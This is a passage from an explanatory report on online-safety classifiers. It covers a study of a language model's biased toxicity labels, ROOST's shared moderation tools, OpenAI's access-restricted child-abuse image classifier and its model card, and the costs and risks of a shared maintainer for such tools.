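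It can reverse a researcher's conclusions. People say "you" more often when they reply to each other, and more often still deep in a long exchange. With each further level of replies, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. This false rise was larger when Haiku was also shown the comment being answered.

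Agreement figures didn't reveal the fault. Haiku's labels agreed with the crowd's better than Gemma's did. But when both models flagged as many comments as the crowd, toxicity still rose with depth in Haiku's labels, while it fell in Gemma's and the crowd's. Yue and Vance also prove that a model's labels could have a kappa of 0.9 and still show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

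These comments date from 2015 to 2017, so new slang doesn't explain the models' errors. Yue and Vance didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, CoPE or PolicyLM. At least the first two started as general language models and could have the same fault, so an operator should check how they treat friendly replies. Checking takes far fewer labels than training. In Yue and Vance's simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to reject Haiku's rising trend when the comments were chosen partly using the model's own scores.

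### ROOST and the models it distributes

Many sites need the same labels, tests and warnings about new words, so producing them separately seems wasteful. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) in February 2025. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* puts its funding at $27 million.

ROOST offers two free programs, both now at version 1.0. Osprey applies rules to activity on a site as it happens, and Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it. Coop gives human moderators a place to review flagged posts. ROOST also runs a "model community", which it launched alongside gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. The community's models include Roblox's classifier for personal information and PolicyLM, which was added after the launch.

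For the models, ROOST has so far mostly provided distribution and advice. It wrote a guide to policy writing with OpenAI, described in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, and another with Musubi on choosing a model. Such advice is useful because a badly written policy can ruin a good classifier's results. But ROOST describes the community as a way to distribute its partners' models and doesn't promise to retrain them. If OpenAI lost interest in gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST could keep the model available and its instructions up to date, but the weights would still become outdated, as Detoxify's have.

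Meta's transfer of Dynabench to MLCommons is an encouraging precedent for keeping a platform of difficult tests online, but not for retraining the classifiers that came out of it. The last training examples for the Dynabench hate-speech filter date from 2020.

### A closed classifier with published results

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones. It is free but not open. Organisations must apply for access and be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports (ROOST, *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026). Coop, which connects to the classifier, lets them do both.

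OpenAI (2026) published a model card with it that includes results from live use. ROOST calls the card the first for any classifier of this kind. OpenAI estimated that, on user-uploaded images, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would then be about 1.9 times as likely to be right (1/0.52), which matches OpenAI's "about twice".

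Outside companies also tried the tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at fal, which hosts image generators, confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures measure different things on different services, so neither predicts the results another company would get.

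The card also shows a serious weakness in detecting abuse images of Black children. According to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), the main detection score caught about 61.3% of images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. The classifier therefore missed images of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect the company to show improvement. Some of them work with ROOST, which OpenAI helped found, so they are not fully independent of the company, though the figures are unfavorable to it.

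Dated results from live use also give later measurements a baseline. If OpenAI repeats the evaluation in 2027, it can see whether reviewers still confirm as many flags. Yahoo published no such baseline for its image filter in 2016. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's evaluation, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries and OpenAI hasn't released the weights. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared independent tests, and ROOST has begun researching how accurate these tools are.

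### The case for and against a shared maintainer

The strongest practical argument for a shared maintainer is cost. If each judgement cost 10 cents, it would cost about $104,000 per language to have three people label the roughly 345,000 random posts needed to find 1,000 hateful ones. Doing this every year in eight languages would cost about $830,000 a year, or 3% of ROOST's $27 million. Trained native speakers would charge more, but a group of large companies could still afford the work, which a small forum could not.

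A shared maintainer could also help sites notice new words sooner. A moderator who sees "pigeon" on one site could report it, and every other site would receive a tested sentence to add to its own policy. But abusers would also learn from a public list which words to abandon. A private list would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which sites may see it, and small sites are the most likely to be left out.

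Sharing a classifier spreads its mistakes as well. Policy-reading models reduce this risk somewhat, because two sites can use the same weights with different rules. But if the weights contain a fault like Haiku's reaction to "you", every site that uses them will flag too many friendly replies, whatever its policy.

Funding is the other weak point. Hartmann and colleagues' requirements for a successor to Perspective include independence from any one company and funding that survives one backer's exit. ROOST comes closer than Perspective to meeting these two because it has several backers. But its founders are all technology companies, which could cut their safety budgets at the same time. They also make some of the models that ROOST would have to criticise.

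These objections are weaker against shared testing than against a shared classifier or a shared definition of harm. ROOST could publish new test results every year for its partners' models, Detoxify and Falcons.ai's nudity filter, and each site could still choose its own classifier and write its own rules.
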